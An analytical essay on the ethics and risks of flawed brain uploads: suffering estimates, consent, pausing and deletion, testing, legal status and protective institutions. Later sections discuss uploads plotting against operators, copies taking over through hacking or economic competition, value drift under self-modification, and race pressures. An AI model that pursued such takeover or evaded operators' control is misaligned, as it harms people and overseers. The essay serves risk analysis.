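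Metzinger suggests that engineers might prevent suffering in some artificial systems by making them conscious without identifying with a self, since such identification is one of his conditions for suffering. An upload's makers could not use this solution, because a person's sense of self is part of what they are trying to copy. His case for caution therefore applies especially strongly to emulation.

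Critics have attacked the proposal from several directions:

- *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound as it stands and says that it rests on a category error.
- *The problem of artificial suffering*, a forum post that largely agrees with Metzinger, objects that he does too little to show that artificial consciousness is likely, does not say which research the ban would cover, and passes over the happy experiences it might prevent. It still considers emulation probably the likeliest route to artificial suffering in the medium term.
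- Bostrom and Shulman thought in 2023 that calls for government regulation of digital minds were premature. They preferred that developers avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even minds that would approve of having been created.

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that good institutions could protect emulations without a ban. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but gives the new guardian a device that can alter the child's mind or kill the child. It would be permissible to accept in a world where everyone is reliably just, but wrong in a world of sadists. He concludes that the ethics of creating such a vulnerable being depends on how others are likely to treat it.

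This is a good reply to worries about cruelty, but not to the worry about defective uploads, because a perfectly kind guardian could still start a model with a fault that made it miserable. Chomanski sets the second worry aside by assuming that people have found ways to limit and detect accidental suffering.

The ban's timing is also a problem, because it might end just as human emulation became possible. Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Until then, if emulating a mouse counts as knowingly risking consciousness, the ban would mainly stop animal experiments, which are the ones most likely to reveal faults before anyone emulates a person. A ban on human emulation alone, lifted only after animal emulations had stayed well for a natural lifespan, would avoid this problem but allow more suffering in emulated mice.

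### Adding up the harm

Metzinger is right that nobody can calculate the risk with any confidence. A rough formula can still show what it depends on:

expected harm = number of runs × probability of consciousness × subjective duration × intensity

Suppose a project has 1,000 failed runs, each lasting one subjective day and each with a 10% chance of being conscious. The expected total is 100 days of conscious experience. If harm is measured as days of experience multiplied by average distress on a scale from 0 to 10, the expected harm is 700 units when average distress is 7 and 200 units when it is 2.

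The figure of 100 days is an average, so the actual total may differ. If the 10% reflects doubt about whether any software can be conscious, then the emulation suffers either in all the runs or in none, with a 10% chance of 1,000 days of suffering and a 90% chance of no suffering. A cautious person might consider this worse than a certain 100 days.

Intensity is the hardest factor to measure. Metzinger proposes counting the moments in which a conscious self experiences something as bad, and later adding a measure of how bad each one is. The count would need a baseline, because ordinary life contains many such moments. In his small pilot study, students received messages at random times and decided whether they would relive the moment just before each one. They said yes 31% of the time. An upload that gave the same answers might be no worse off than the original person.

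Scanning more people adds relatively little to the total amount of experience. If developers scan 20 people and run each failed model once, for a day at natural speed, the models live through 20 subjective days. If they scan one person and run 1,000 copies of the failed model for a day at five times natural speed, the copies live through 5,000. The second project destroys 19 fewer brains but creates 250 times as much experience. Because runs cost much less than scans, the harm could keep growing without any new volunteers.

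Some philosophers doubt that exact copies add to the harm. If 1,000 computers run the same program on the same inputs, they argue, there is only one experience. Bostrom and Shulman disagree and think two runs contain twice as much experience as one. In the 1,000-computer case, the choice between these views could change the estimate of harm a thousandfold. It matters less for trial and error, because developers usually change something each time.

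The faster an upload runs, the more subjective time it could spend suffering before anyone notices. If an upload fell into distress just after its operators went home, and they returned 12 hours later, it would have suffered for six minutes at 1/120 of natural speed, or two and a half days at five times natural speed. If future computers ran emulations 1,000 times faster than a brain, it would have suffered for 500 days.

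## Consent, care and deletion

People can volunteer to risk their own lives, but much of the harm from a failed upload would fall on the mind that woke up afterwards. It is doubtful whether anyone can consent to that harm in advance, and the answer partly determines what developers owe such a mind.

### Whether a volunteer can consent for the upload

Research subjects normally have to understand the risks before they agree, and they can withdraw whenever they like. Uploading makes both difficult. Feygin and colleagues want volunteers to prove that they understand the consent form, but admit that nobody could list all the risks. They compare uploading to the Human Genome Project, whose donors could not take their DNA sequences back out of a public database. A volunteer who survived the scan and then regretted it would face a worse problem, because withdrawing might mean deleting an upload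 who wanted to live.

The upload would also know other people's secrets, so Feygin and colleagues suggest seeking consent from the volunteer's family and other close relations. A spouse could reasonably demand limits on who may inspect those memories, but a full veto would give relatives great power over someone else's life.

Some supporters of uploading argue that it is more ethical to experiment on a copy of oneself than on a cat or a monkey. Unlike an animal, the copy would wake up remembering that it had agreed, and would probably still find its reasons convincing. The usual reply is that the copy is a new subject who remembers somebody else's decision.

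Whether or not the upload is the same person as the volunteer, the volunteer's consent might justify starting the upload but could not justify keeping it running against its will. If it is the same person, it did agree, but people who agree to an experiment can change their minds. Researchers cannot keep someone in a drug trial who is begging to leave, even if that person signed a consent form last week. If the upload is a different person, the volunteer is more like a parent deciding for a child, and American research rules sharply limit the risks that parents may accept in studies that would not benefit the child.

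Defects further weaken the case for relying on the volunteer's consent. A faithful copy shares the volunteer's values, so that consent is good evidence of what the copy would accept. A distorted upload might not understand the volunteer's reasons, and one that had lost its recent memories might not know that it had volunteered.

The argument also does not show that developers should skip animal experiments. A human copy could dread its own deletion or grieve for its family, and animal emulations could reveal many of the faults they share with human ones before any person was at risk. Once developers have learned what they can from animals, the argument supports starting with a copy of an informed volunteer rather than a copy of someone who donated their brain to science without considering emulation. Volunteers could also test each experiment by asking whether they would accept it if they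 were certain to wake up as the copy, and authorise only those that pass.

### Scanning the living and the dead

Sandberg told Live Science that destructive scanning would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. That probability depends on whether the upload is sound and whether it would be the same person as the volunteer. If a method produces a sound upload 30% of the time, and a volunteer thinks there is a 50% chance that a sound upload would be them, they would estimate their chance of surviving at 15%. Better engineering could raise the 30% to nearly 100%, but no experiment is likely to settle whether the upload would be the same person.

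Experts disagree about whether a copied person survives, so their opinions would not help the volunteer much. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% of philosophers thought the person would die, and 35% thought they would survive. McKenzie and colleagues also surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. Of these, 73% at least leaned towards thinking an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way.

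It is hard to see how an ethics committee could approve scanning a healthy 40-year-old for a 15% chance of survival, though it might do so for someone with two weeks to live.

The law makes good scans harder to obtain. In every jurisdiction that McKenzie and colleagues know of, preservation of a human can start only after legal death, so even under ideal conditions a team usually begins up to ten minutes after the heart stops. Researchers working with laboratory animals can begin while the heart is still beating, which preserves the brain better. A patient who has already arranged an assisted death would lose very little if preservation started a few minutes earlier, and it might save some memories. But if the law allowed this, a company seeking undamaged brains would have a reason to encourage its clients to schedule their deaths. Transplant medicine handles a similar conflict by keeping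 the doctors who treat a dying patient separate from the team that wants the organs, and brain preservation would need to do the same.

The case for accepting a flawed upload may look strongest when the person is already dead. Some advocates say that living as an upload that can recognise its family is clearly better than being dead. They compare refusing to run such an upload with letting accident victims die to spare them the discomfort of their injuries.

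This comparison leaves out uploads whose lives would be worse than no life at all, and the fact that a preserved brain can wait. Suppose running an upload today would give it a 20% chance of a good life and a 30% chance of a miserable one, and in 50 years the figures would be 90% and 2%. An accident victim has to accept today's odds, but a preserved person could wait for the better ones without any loss they would notice, provided their brain stayed intact.

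Dying volunteers need their brains preserved soon, but they do not need to be among the first uploads. Waiting has risks, since the organisation storing the brain could go bankrupt and the person's friends would grow old. Someone also has to go first eventually. But being "better than being dead" is a weak reason to start uploading people while most attempts still fail.

Developers would also need to know what the dead had agreed to. Many people who pay for preservation hope for revival by any method that works, but some do not believe that an emulation would be them. Running an upload of someone who wanted only to have their biological brain repaired would ignore the instructions they left.

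### What pausing, deleting, restoring and repairing would do

Once a failed upload is running, its operators could pause it, delete it, restore an earlier saved state, or try to repair it. How serious each step is depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. McKenzie and colleagues describe two views among supporters of emulation. On the memory view, a person consists mainly of their memories, so ending one copy may be acceptable if the memories survive in another. On the branching view, each copy becomes a distinct person as soon as it separates from the others, so ending it kills that person.

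Pausing stops all activity in the model and leaves its state unchanged. The upload would notice nothing, however long the pause lasted. In his essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth imagines a doctor reassuring a patient whose heart and brain will stop for an hour. The doctor says the patient should simply "reboot", as if waking from anaesthesia after normal surgery. Both views of identity can accept this comparison, because a single mind stops and then carries on.

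Pausing is the obvious first response to distress because it ends the suffering at once, even if nobody has found the cause yet. But an upload paused in the middle of a panic will resume in the same panic, so its operators should change something before they restart it. Long pauses also do harm, since an upload that woke after 60 years might find that everyone it loved had died.

Deleting an upload, along with every state saved since it first woke, ends that mind for good. If the scan survives, developers could build another upload of the same volunteer. On the memory view, the only loss would then be what the failed upload had learned and experienced. On the branching view, the operators would have killed one person and created another. For simplicity, Kent assumes that several emulations of one brain can all preserve the person's identity, but even then, deleting one would cut short the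 life it was leading.

Pausing an upload would stop its pain as completely as deleting it would. Deletion is therefore never the only way to end its pain, as death may be for a human patient whom no drug can relieve. Deletion adds only the certainty that nobody will ever restart the upload, which could matter a great deal to one that feared theft or did not trust its operators' successors.

Restoring an earlier saved state is harder to classify. Suppose an upload is well on Monday but has broken down by Friday, so its operators delete Friday's version and restart Monday's. On the memory view, the person has lost four days of memories, much as a patient may lose the hours around an operation, while on the branching view, Friday's upload has died. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary ones. How much is lost surely matters too.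 Few people would risk their lives to keep their memories of the past five minutes, but losing ten years could mean losing a marriage and a career.

Restoring an upload from a saved copy also restores any hidden fault in that copy. Operators who restored the same saved copy 50 times might cause 50 breakdowns, and the upload would remember none of the earlier ones.

Suppose a faulty learning rule has left an upload confused for three months before engineers identify the fault. They could correct the rule in the upload's latest saved state, and the same mind would recover and remember its illness. This is medical treatment on both the memory view and the branching view. They could instead rebuild the model from the original scan with the corrected rule. The new upload would wake clear-headed with no memory of those months, but the old one would remain in storage, still ill. Rebuilding is a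 cure with some amnesia on the memory view, but on the branching view it helps somebody else. The engineers might well prefer to rebuild, since correcting the rule would not undo three months of wrongly learned connections.

Some uploads might refuse treatment. An upload might, for example, have become calmer and kinder through an error and lived happily for five years. The volunteer might have wanted the error corrected, but the upload would lose its current character. Doctors generally may not treat competent adults against their will, even to restore them to their former selves, and the same rule seems right here. When an upload is too confused to decide, engineers could follow the volunteer's earlier wishes and use the volunteer's test scores and medical history to judge what recovery would look like. They should not also remove the upload's anger at them, because that would be treatment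 for the engineers' benefit.

### Patients whom nobody can cure

Sandberg foresaw a practical problem with treating failed uploads as people. If it is wrong to switch off a human in a certain condition, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he warned that this could leave "a large number of emulation 'patients' requiring significant resources". These patients would not help improve the technology and would have no realistic chance of a cure.

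At the prices estimated earlier, keeping 50 such patients running would cost at least $1.75 billion per subjective year, which would put developers under great pressure to decide that the patients were not people.

The hard disks needed to hold an upload's saved state would cost tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as running the upload for an hour. Sandberg's problem is therefore severe only if operators are not allowed to pause uploads.

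A long pause is easy to defend for an upload that is in agony or too incoherent to want anything. It is harder to defend for one that can't form new memories but enjoys its days. Pausing that upload for 50 years to save money would be like putting a disabled patient into a coma because nursing care is expensive. A compromise is to run it for one subjective day a month, which would cut the annual cost to between about $1 million and $23 million per upload. The upload would experience those days as consecutive, though its visitors would seem to age 30 times as fast as normal.

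Pausing an upload also changes what "no realistic chance of a cure" means. A human patient needs a cure within their lifetime, whereas a stored upload could wait for centuries. Some damage would still be permanent, because no later advance could recover personal details that the scan missed.

Someone would have to pay to store and care for failed uploads after the developer lost interest or went out of business. Nuclear plant operators in many countries must set money aside to dismantle their reactors, and developers could likewise fund this storage and care before starting the first upload. Feygin and colleagues already want lifelong support for the volunteers. A fund for the uploads would be a natural extension of that support, and it would give developers a financial reason to reduce the number of failures.

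### Whether testing wrongs the upload

Good care requires tests, but some tests might mistreat the upload. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that a company could commit against Emma, their imaginary emulation. They are writing about alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals compatible with human values, but developers looking for defects might use several of the same methods.

One of the ten wrongs is destruction. Emma's makers discard many versions of her, and Bradley and Saad argue that this would ordinarily count as destroying people. The company cannot plead self-defence, because the early versions threaten nobody and the company itself created whatever danger the later ones pose. Bradley and Saad doubt that saving backups would help, because it would multiply the minds that the company had wrongly created, there is no obvious rule for when to save one, and someone could still destroy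 the backups later. The first objection seems weak, since a stored state that nobody runs has no experiences. The last is a serious problem for any plan that relies on storage.

Emma's makers also deceive her. They repeatedly let her believe that she has escaped into the real world, to see what she does. Tests for defects would usually need milder tricks, such as an unexpected memory test. Psychologists who deceive their subjects normally explain the deception afterwards. Testers could do the same, but if they then restored an earlier saved state to repeat the test, the upload would forget both the test and the explanation.

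Confinement is less clearly wrong at first. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person wrongs them however comfortable the prison is. But a new upload might only be able to run on its developer's machines, which makes it more like a patient in intensive care. Patients can ask to leave, though, so if a healthy upload asked to move and another operator offered to run it, the developer could no longer justify confining it by comparison with a hospital, unless the upload was dangerous.

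Bradley and Saad repeatedly point out that Emma's treatment is not primarily for her benefit. Testing for defects can differ most from what she endures in this respect, because a test is for an upload's benefit if it finds a fault and leads to that upload's repair, but not if it helps only the next upload.

Developers also could not simply make up for the harm later. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who punches a colleague and then points out that he once supported her pay rise, which does not make up for the punch. They add that a generous gift to a stranger cannot repair a theft from someone else. So if 19 uploads suffer and the twentieth flourishes, its happiness does not compensate the others. Even if all 20 are the same person, as someone who holds the memory view might argue, 19 of them would still have had only the bad part of that person's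 life.

Consent might excuse some of these tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that it could in Emma's case, because she cannot agree to the process that first makes her able to agree, and any later consent would come from a mind that the company had shaped to give it. Emma comes from thousands of averaged scans, so she has no earlier self who could have agreed. An upload of one volunteer is in a better position, because the volunteer could agree before the scan to a week of surprise tests, and the upload would probably remember doing so.

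The upload would still need a way to withdraw, which is difficult if it does not know it is in a test. The testers and the person being scanned could agree on a stop signal before the scan. The testers would promise to end any test when the upload used the signal, even if it believed it was in the real world. This would protect only uploads that could remember the signal and use it.

Developers could object that emulations might feel nothing. Bradley and Saad reply that it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that an emulation like Emma has interests comparable to a human's. They argue that even a 1% chance would require a justification because so many copies and years of experience are at stake, and airlines are not allowed to expose passengers to anything like that risk.

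### Protection from the operators

A promise to honour a stop signal gives an upload little protection if nobody can enforce it. Chomanski calls a person extremely vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. An upload would depend on its operator in this way for every moment of its existence. Adults choose to accept some dependence, such as on a pilot when they board a plane, but an upload might wake up already dependent and stay that way for life.

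Chomanski concludes that uploads need institutions to protect them, but he distrusts the obvious ones. Interest groups could capture a licensing system for developers. He cites studies that found child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and notes that there is little evidence that research ethics boards protect human subjects. The American Animal Welfare Act does not cover farm animals, or the rats and mice that laboratories use most. In each case, he worries that regulators are as self-interested and poorly informed as the people they regulate.

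Chomanski proposes using competition to protect uploads. Uploads would earn money and pay private agencies to protect them, and could switch agencies if the first did a poor job. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes. Animal emulations could not sign contracts, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

Few early uploads would earn enough to pay for their own computing, let alone a protection agency. A badly damaged upload, like an animal, would also be unable to compare agencies or complain about them. As a partial answer, Chomanski suggests in a footnote that people could sign up with an agency before their scan if uploading preserves identity. The arrangement might work even if uploading does not preserve identity. American states let people set up trusts for their pets, with a human who can enforce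 the terms, and a volunteer could fund a guardian for their upload in a similar way.

Switching operators would also be less simple than it sounds, because moving an upload means copying it, and the old operator could secretly keep the original. The transferred copy would not know that the original still existed.

Chomanski himself discusses two other difficulties. Developers might work in secret, though he thinks such a project would involve too many people and resources to hide easily. Hiding one will be easier if computing becomes much cheaper. Countries might also narrow their definitions of abuse to compete for research, and he admits he does not know how to prevent this.

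His evidence shows that single regulators often fail, but he has no example of competing agencies succeeding with clients who cannot speak for themselves. Combining a regulator with competing agencies seems safer. A public authority could set minimum standards and require every volunteer to name a guardian, while independent organisations competed to provide the guardians. The upload would still have some protection if either part of the system failed.

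### Rules for the first runs

There are almost no detailed rules for failed uploads. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes emulation research, has published the most relevant general principles. The overview of its *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. It calls on researchers to anticipate failures and set up oversight in advance, but gives no rule for when to pause or delete an upload.

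The table compares it with other proposals. The last two rows adapt tools that hospitals and clinical trials already use.

| Proposal | What it would require | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Carboncopies Foundation | Safety review, transparency and accountability | When to pause, repair or delete |
| Linssen and Koene | Legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of standardized tests | What to do with an upload that fails them |
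| List of rights in Gizmodo | No shutdown, experiments or editing against the upload's will | Who decides if the upload cannot express its will |
| Advance directive | The volunteer's written instructions for what to do if the upload fails | What happens if the upload disagrees |
| Stopping rule | A pause whenever agreed warning signs appear | Distress that produces none of those signs |

In an advance directive, a volunteer could specify which disabilities they would accept, who should make decisions for a confused upload, and how long to keep it in storage. The directive could also make volunteering more reasonable. A dying person might accept a 30% risk of waking up in misery if a trusted friend could pause the upload within minutes, but refuse the same risk if the misery might continue for years.

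Doctors already know the main weakness of such directives from patients with dementia, who sometimes seem content with lives they once said they would not want. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia based on a directive she had written earlier, although she resisted at the end. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may act on such directives. An upload could raise the same conflict more sharply, since on the branching view somebody else wrote the directive. Operators could treat the directive as permission to pause a distressed or incoherent upload, but never to delete one that objects.

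Stopping rules have a precedent in clinical trials, where an independent committee can end a trial early if too many patients come to harm. For uploads, much of the monitoring would have to be automatic, since a fast emulation could suffer for a long time before a person noticed. A program could pause the emulation whenever its activity resembled severe pain or panic. Because a short pause does almost no harm and a missed episode could mean days of agony, the developers could make the program very sensitive and accept many false alarms. A hundred unnecessary ten-minute pauses would add up to less than a day.

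A second kind of rule would pause the whole project. Developers might agree that if two uploads showed the same unexplained fault, or if failed runs added up to 30 subjective days, they would start no new uploads until outsiders had reviewed the evidence. They should set these limits before the first run, when they are not yet excited by a near-success or desperate to justify the money they have spent.

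### What the law covers now

No country appears to have a law written for uploads, and existing rules fit them badly. American federal rules define a human subject as a living individual, so they would protect a volunteer before a destructive scan but probably not the upload that ran afterwards. Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical research ethics, might cover research on an upload because it applies to identifiable human data. The declaration is influential, but it is guidance for researchers and does not make an upload a legal person.

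Preservation is in a similar position. McKenzie and colleagues note that no regulator has approved a biostasis procedure as a medical therapy. They asked practitioners when a regulator might first approve one based on measurements such as intact wiring. The largest group said they did not know, and the most common prediction was between 2060 and 2100.

Some laws could work against uploads. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and it is unclear whether a court would count a copied human mind as AI. European data protection law gives living people a qualified right to have their personal data erased. If a court treated an upload as the volunteer's personal data, a volunteer who survived the scan and later regretted it might be able to demand the upload's deletion, and the upload would have no legal right to object.

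## The danger flawed uploads could pose to others

Most defective uploads would be no danger to anyone. An upload in a seizure-like state could not break into a computer, and one that forgot every conversation within minutes could not carry out a long plan. To do serious harm, a flawed upload would have to be good at something like programming, persuasion or biology. Someone would also have to give it access to the outside world, or fail to stop it from getting access.

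Damage could change an upload's values or stability but leave its skills intact. Its owner could then make thousands of copies and perhaps speed them up, and a developer racing competitors might use them without waiting for something better.

### How skill could survive the damage

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. His IQ was still far above average, but he went bankrupt, could not keep a job and divorced twice, because he no longer made sensible decisions about his own life. An upload with similar damage might pass a professional exam and still have terrible judgement.

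Attempts to repair an upload could widen the gap between its skills and its values. Developers who did not know how some part of the brain worked might train a neural network to replace it, keeping whatever made the emulation perform better. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Benson-Tilsen argues that training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to be human-like or good. The repaired upload might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, then gradually become more alien as its artificial learning rules took effect.

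Damage usually makes a mind less competent, but developers would not deploy the typical damaged upload. If 990 out of 1,000 faulty uploads were plainly impaired and the other ten were excellent programmers, a company would copy the ten, even if the damage had also changed their values.

The case of EVR is also somewhat reassuring, because secretly plotting against one's operators takes the kind of long-term planning that he had lost. An upload like him would be more likely to cause an accident, or to do whatever a malicious owner asked, than to plot against its operators. An owner could make up for its poor planning by giving it short tasks and restarting it from a saved state after each one.

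Some buyers might want emulations with certain defects. Feygin and colleagues expect armed forces to be interested in emulations, which could fight without rest. An army might see a lack of fear or remorse as an advantage, even if it resulted from a scanning error.

### Copies and races

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, explains why minds in software could have much larger effects than one person acting alone. If enough computers were already available, a developer could quickly copy one digital mind billions of times. Faster hardware would let each copy think faster, and copies of one person might cooperate more easily than strangers do. Salamon suggests that a group of copies could take over through economic competition or hacking. If a fault had made the first upload ruthless, every copy would be ruthless too.

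Shulman (2012) argued in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that productive but unstable or inhuman emulations might come before trustworthy ones, and that a business or state that waited would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage.

A company might deploy a flawed upload without repairing it first because other people would bear most of the cost of an accident. Suppose deploying now would win a $10 billion market, while spending another year on repairs would leave only a 50% chance of winning it. Deploying now also carries a 20% risk of an accident that would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. That risk lowers the company's expected gain by only $400 million, to $9.6 billion, which is still more than the $5 billion it could expect from waiting. The expected cost to everyone else is $10 billion. Making the company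 pay for all the damage would reverse its decision, but only if it could afford to pay and someone survived the accident to collect.

### Who would volunteer first

Even an accurate upload might be reckless if the original person was. Early destructive scans would offer poor odds of survival, so they might attract people unusually willing to take risks. For example, if one person in ten were reckless, and reckless people were 20 times as likely as others to volunteer, about 69% of the volunteers would be reckless.

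Later decisions could strengthen this effect. Cautious or squeamish uploads would refuse to test random changes on copies of themselves to become more intelligent, so those that went ahead would tend to be those least troubled by the risks.

Some early volunteers, though, would be dying patients with little to lose rather than gamblers, and developers could also use brains that people had arranged to preserve years earlier. Some uploading enthusiasts worry a great deal about advanced AI, which might make them more careful with their own abilities, but this probably has less influence than the odds of surviving the scan.

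Developers could also select against recklessness. Feygin and colleagues want the first upload to value honesty and the welfare of all people, and to care little about power. They also favour candidates who value "stimulation" (excitement, novelty and challenge), because research links this value to life satisfaction. But a developer worried about risk-taking would have reason to drop this criterion.

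### Making an upload more intelligent

Selecting for intelligence could change an upload's values as well as its mood, for example by making it less fond of its family. Salamon warns that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

The drift could build up over many rounds of changes. Suppose, as a crude measure, that each round preserves 95% of an upload's values. After 20 rounds, only about 36% would remain. Less would be lost if each improved upload had enough time to work out how to make the next change more safely. If every round caused half as much drift as the one before, about 90% of the original values would survive, however many rounds followed.

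This suggests leaving long gaps between rounds. Another option is to stop early, when uploads are only a little more intelligent than people, and ask them to work on AI safety instead of improving themselves.

Modified uploads are more likely than other advanced AI to lead to something between an excellent future and human extinction, because they would start with human values and might lose only some of them. People who fear advanced AI often expect one of those two extremes, depending on whether developers give a very powerful AI the right goals. Uploads that still valued friendship but no longer cared about fairness, for example, might run a society far worse than it could have been, but people would still be alive. There is also a small chance of something worse than extinction, since human minds are capable of cruelty and revenge.

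### Whether human values would make uploads safe

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists Bostrom's three reasons why emulation might be a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives. People and emulations could understand each other, emulations would inherit human values, and the transition would be slower. Emulation would only have to be safer than other kinds of AI, not completely safe, to be worth pursuing on these grounds.

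Bradley and Saad include a similar debate in their story about Emma. Some characters are reassured because humanity has mostly raised new human minds without catastrophe. Others point out that humans threatened the survival of less capable hominid species, and fear that emulations could do the same to humans.

The argument that uploads would be safe because they inherit the original person's values is strongest for faithful uploads and weakest for flawed ones. If a fault has altered an upload's compassion, the original person's compassion does not protect others.

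Even faithful uploads might be dangerous if they became much more powerful than everyone else. People behave well partly because others can resist or punish them, and an upload that could make a million loyal copies of itself might be harder to resist or punish than any living person. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter notes that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and expects enhanced uploads to create extreme inequality.

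### Regulation, monopoly or openness

Modifying uploads slowly and carefully works only if nobody else rushes ahead. One proposal is therefore to regulate emulation heavily or let a single organisation control it. Either could remove much of the pressure to deploy flawed uploads, and a monopoly could also choose its first volunteers without worrying that a rival would scan someone sooner.

A monopoly would have serious drawbacks. Its owners might become a threat to everyone else. Salamon notes that a "Big Brother" could keep restoring an upload from a saved state to stop its goals from changing. This would preserve obedience just as effectively as kindness. Uploads could not move to a better operator if there was only one. Outside researchers would also have fewer chances to find a fault that affected every upload the monopoly made.

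Regulation would leave more organisations in the field, but it would have to cover every country able to build uploads. If one country required a two-year safety test and another did not, developers might move to the second. Chomanski's doubts about regulators apply here too.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) tentatively recommends open science and free software, but the advice depends on computer security. Openness should make emulation safer if owners can protect their computers. It may be more dangerous if thieves can easily take those computers over, because anyone with the software could then run uploads on them. Eckersley and Sandberg think it may be more likely that owners can protect their computers, but they do not claim to have settled the question.

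Developers could compromise between openness and monopoly by publishing their test results and the faults they discover but keeping the scans secret. Publishing would help others avoid the same failures. Keeping the scans secret would also protect the volunteers, since anyone who stole a scan would have a copy of the person, or at least the means of making one.

### Partial brain models and AI

Research on emulation could be dangerous long before anyone runs an upload. Bostrom expected this research to lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain, before it produced even a distorted human mind. He considers this kind of AI undesirable because programmers could build it without fully understanding it. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* reports his view that it is less safe than either emulation or AI built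 from scratch.

Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers will be able to model parts of the brain, such as the way a neuron changes over several days, long before they can emulate a person. AI companies could take such a model, or even an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it to do profitable work. The resulting system would have some of what makes brains powerful, but not the parts that make people care about one another. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that only complete success would bring the benefits of a trustworthy human mind in software. Secrecy would be unlikely to help, because such a large project would probably leak.

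Investors are already funding brain research to improve AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that plans to study cortical columns, structures that may play a key role in how the brain processes information. Flourish mainly wants to build AI that uses much less electricity, but it also plans to sell a model that can learn continuously. It does not intend to upload anybody. The company's existence shows that someone would quickly buy a useful discovery about how the brain learns, but it does not prove that brain research will speed up AI.

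Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that two other researchers, Koene and Sandberg, discussed whether emulation research would help AI and concluded that it might not help very much. If developers copied a brain without understanding it, they would have little to pass on to AI researchers.

In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's article, Byrnes agrees that a project to build complete human emulations would probably do harm, but he defends mapping the brain's wiring. He argues that a wiring map is a snapshot, so it reveals little about how the cortex learns, and that scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. He expects a map to be more useful for studying innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These depend on thousands of small, very different groups of neurons, and understanding them might help developers build AI that cares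 about people.

Another commenter thought the leak hardly mattered, because AI companies were advancing quickly without emulation. Benson-Tilsen answered that the usual case for uploads assumes human brains have important abilities that AI lacks, and that a project that reproduced those abilities in software would also make them available to AI companies.

That answer is sound, but it matters less each time AI gains another ability without copying the brain. One rough estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Most emulation research therefore seems fairly harmless in this respect, although a single discovery about learning could speed up AI far more than the average project does.

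### Whether early uploads would be slow, few and expensive

If someone built a dangerous upload today, the shortage of computers would limit the damage. The world may have the equivalent of roughly 40 million suitable processors at the end of 2026. If each upload needs 20,000, the whole supply could run about 2,000 uploads, and an owner with 1% of it could run 20. The owner could watch 20 uploads closely, and each would be hard to hide because it would cost so much to run.

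The emulations' speed would be limited too. Salamon imagines a country that has a four-year lead in a technology race and emulations that run 1,000 times faster than people. Those emulations could do 4,000 subjective years of work before a rival catches up. At five times natural speed, the most that current hardware might allow, they would have only 20 subjective years.

But these limits could be gone by the time anyone knows how to build an upload. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 futures to see whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience would be the last obstacle. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first became possible.

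| Last obstacle | Share of futures | Emulations that $1 million could run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Between 0.001 and 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Often up to about 1,000, with some results in the billions |
| Scanning | 8% | Often up to about 1,000, with some results in the billions |

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, society gets plenty of warning, because researchers can emulate small animals for years before they can emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period with little visible progress. Sandberg based the model largely on his own guesses and was unsure how seriously to take its most extreme results.

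Today's situation looks more like the last two rows of the table, since processors are already less of an obstacle than scanning and modelling. If the price of computing halved every three years and the first upload arrived in 2050, running it would cost roughly $80 to $310 an hour, about as much as hiring a lawyer. Its owner could then afford to run many copies from the start.

This is why Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while processors were still slow enough to make its effects gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. A larger and more varied group might make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. But following either suggestion would probably produce more faulty uploads, and people could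 repair fewer of them.

### If advanced AI arrives first

The race Shulman described matters most if uploads are the most capable minds a company or government can get, which on present trends they will not be. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects. The experts considered brain simulations the kind of software most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first conscious software to come from machine learning. Most also thought artificial general intelligence would come before conscious software of any kind. Because Caviola and Saad recruited many people with a special interest in digital minds, the sample may not represent experts in general.

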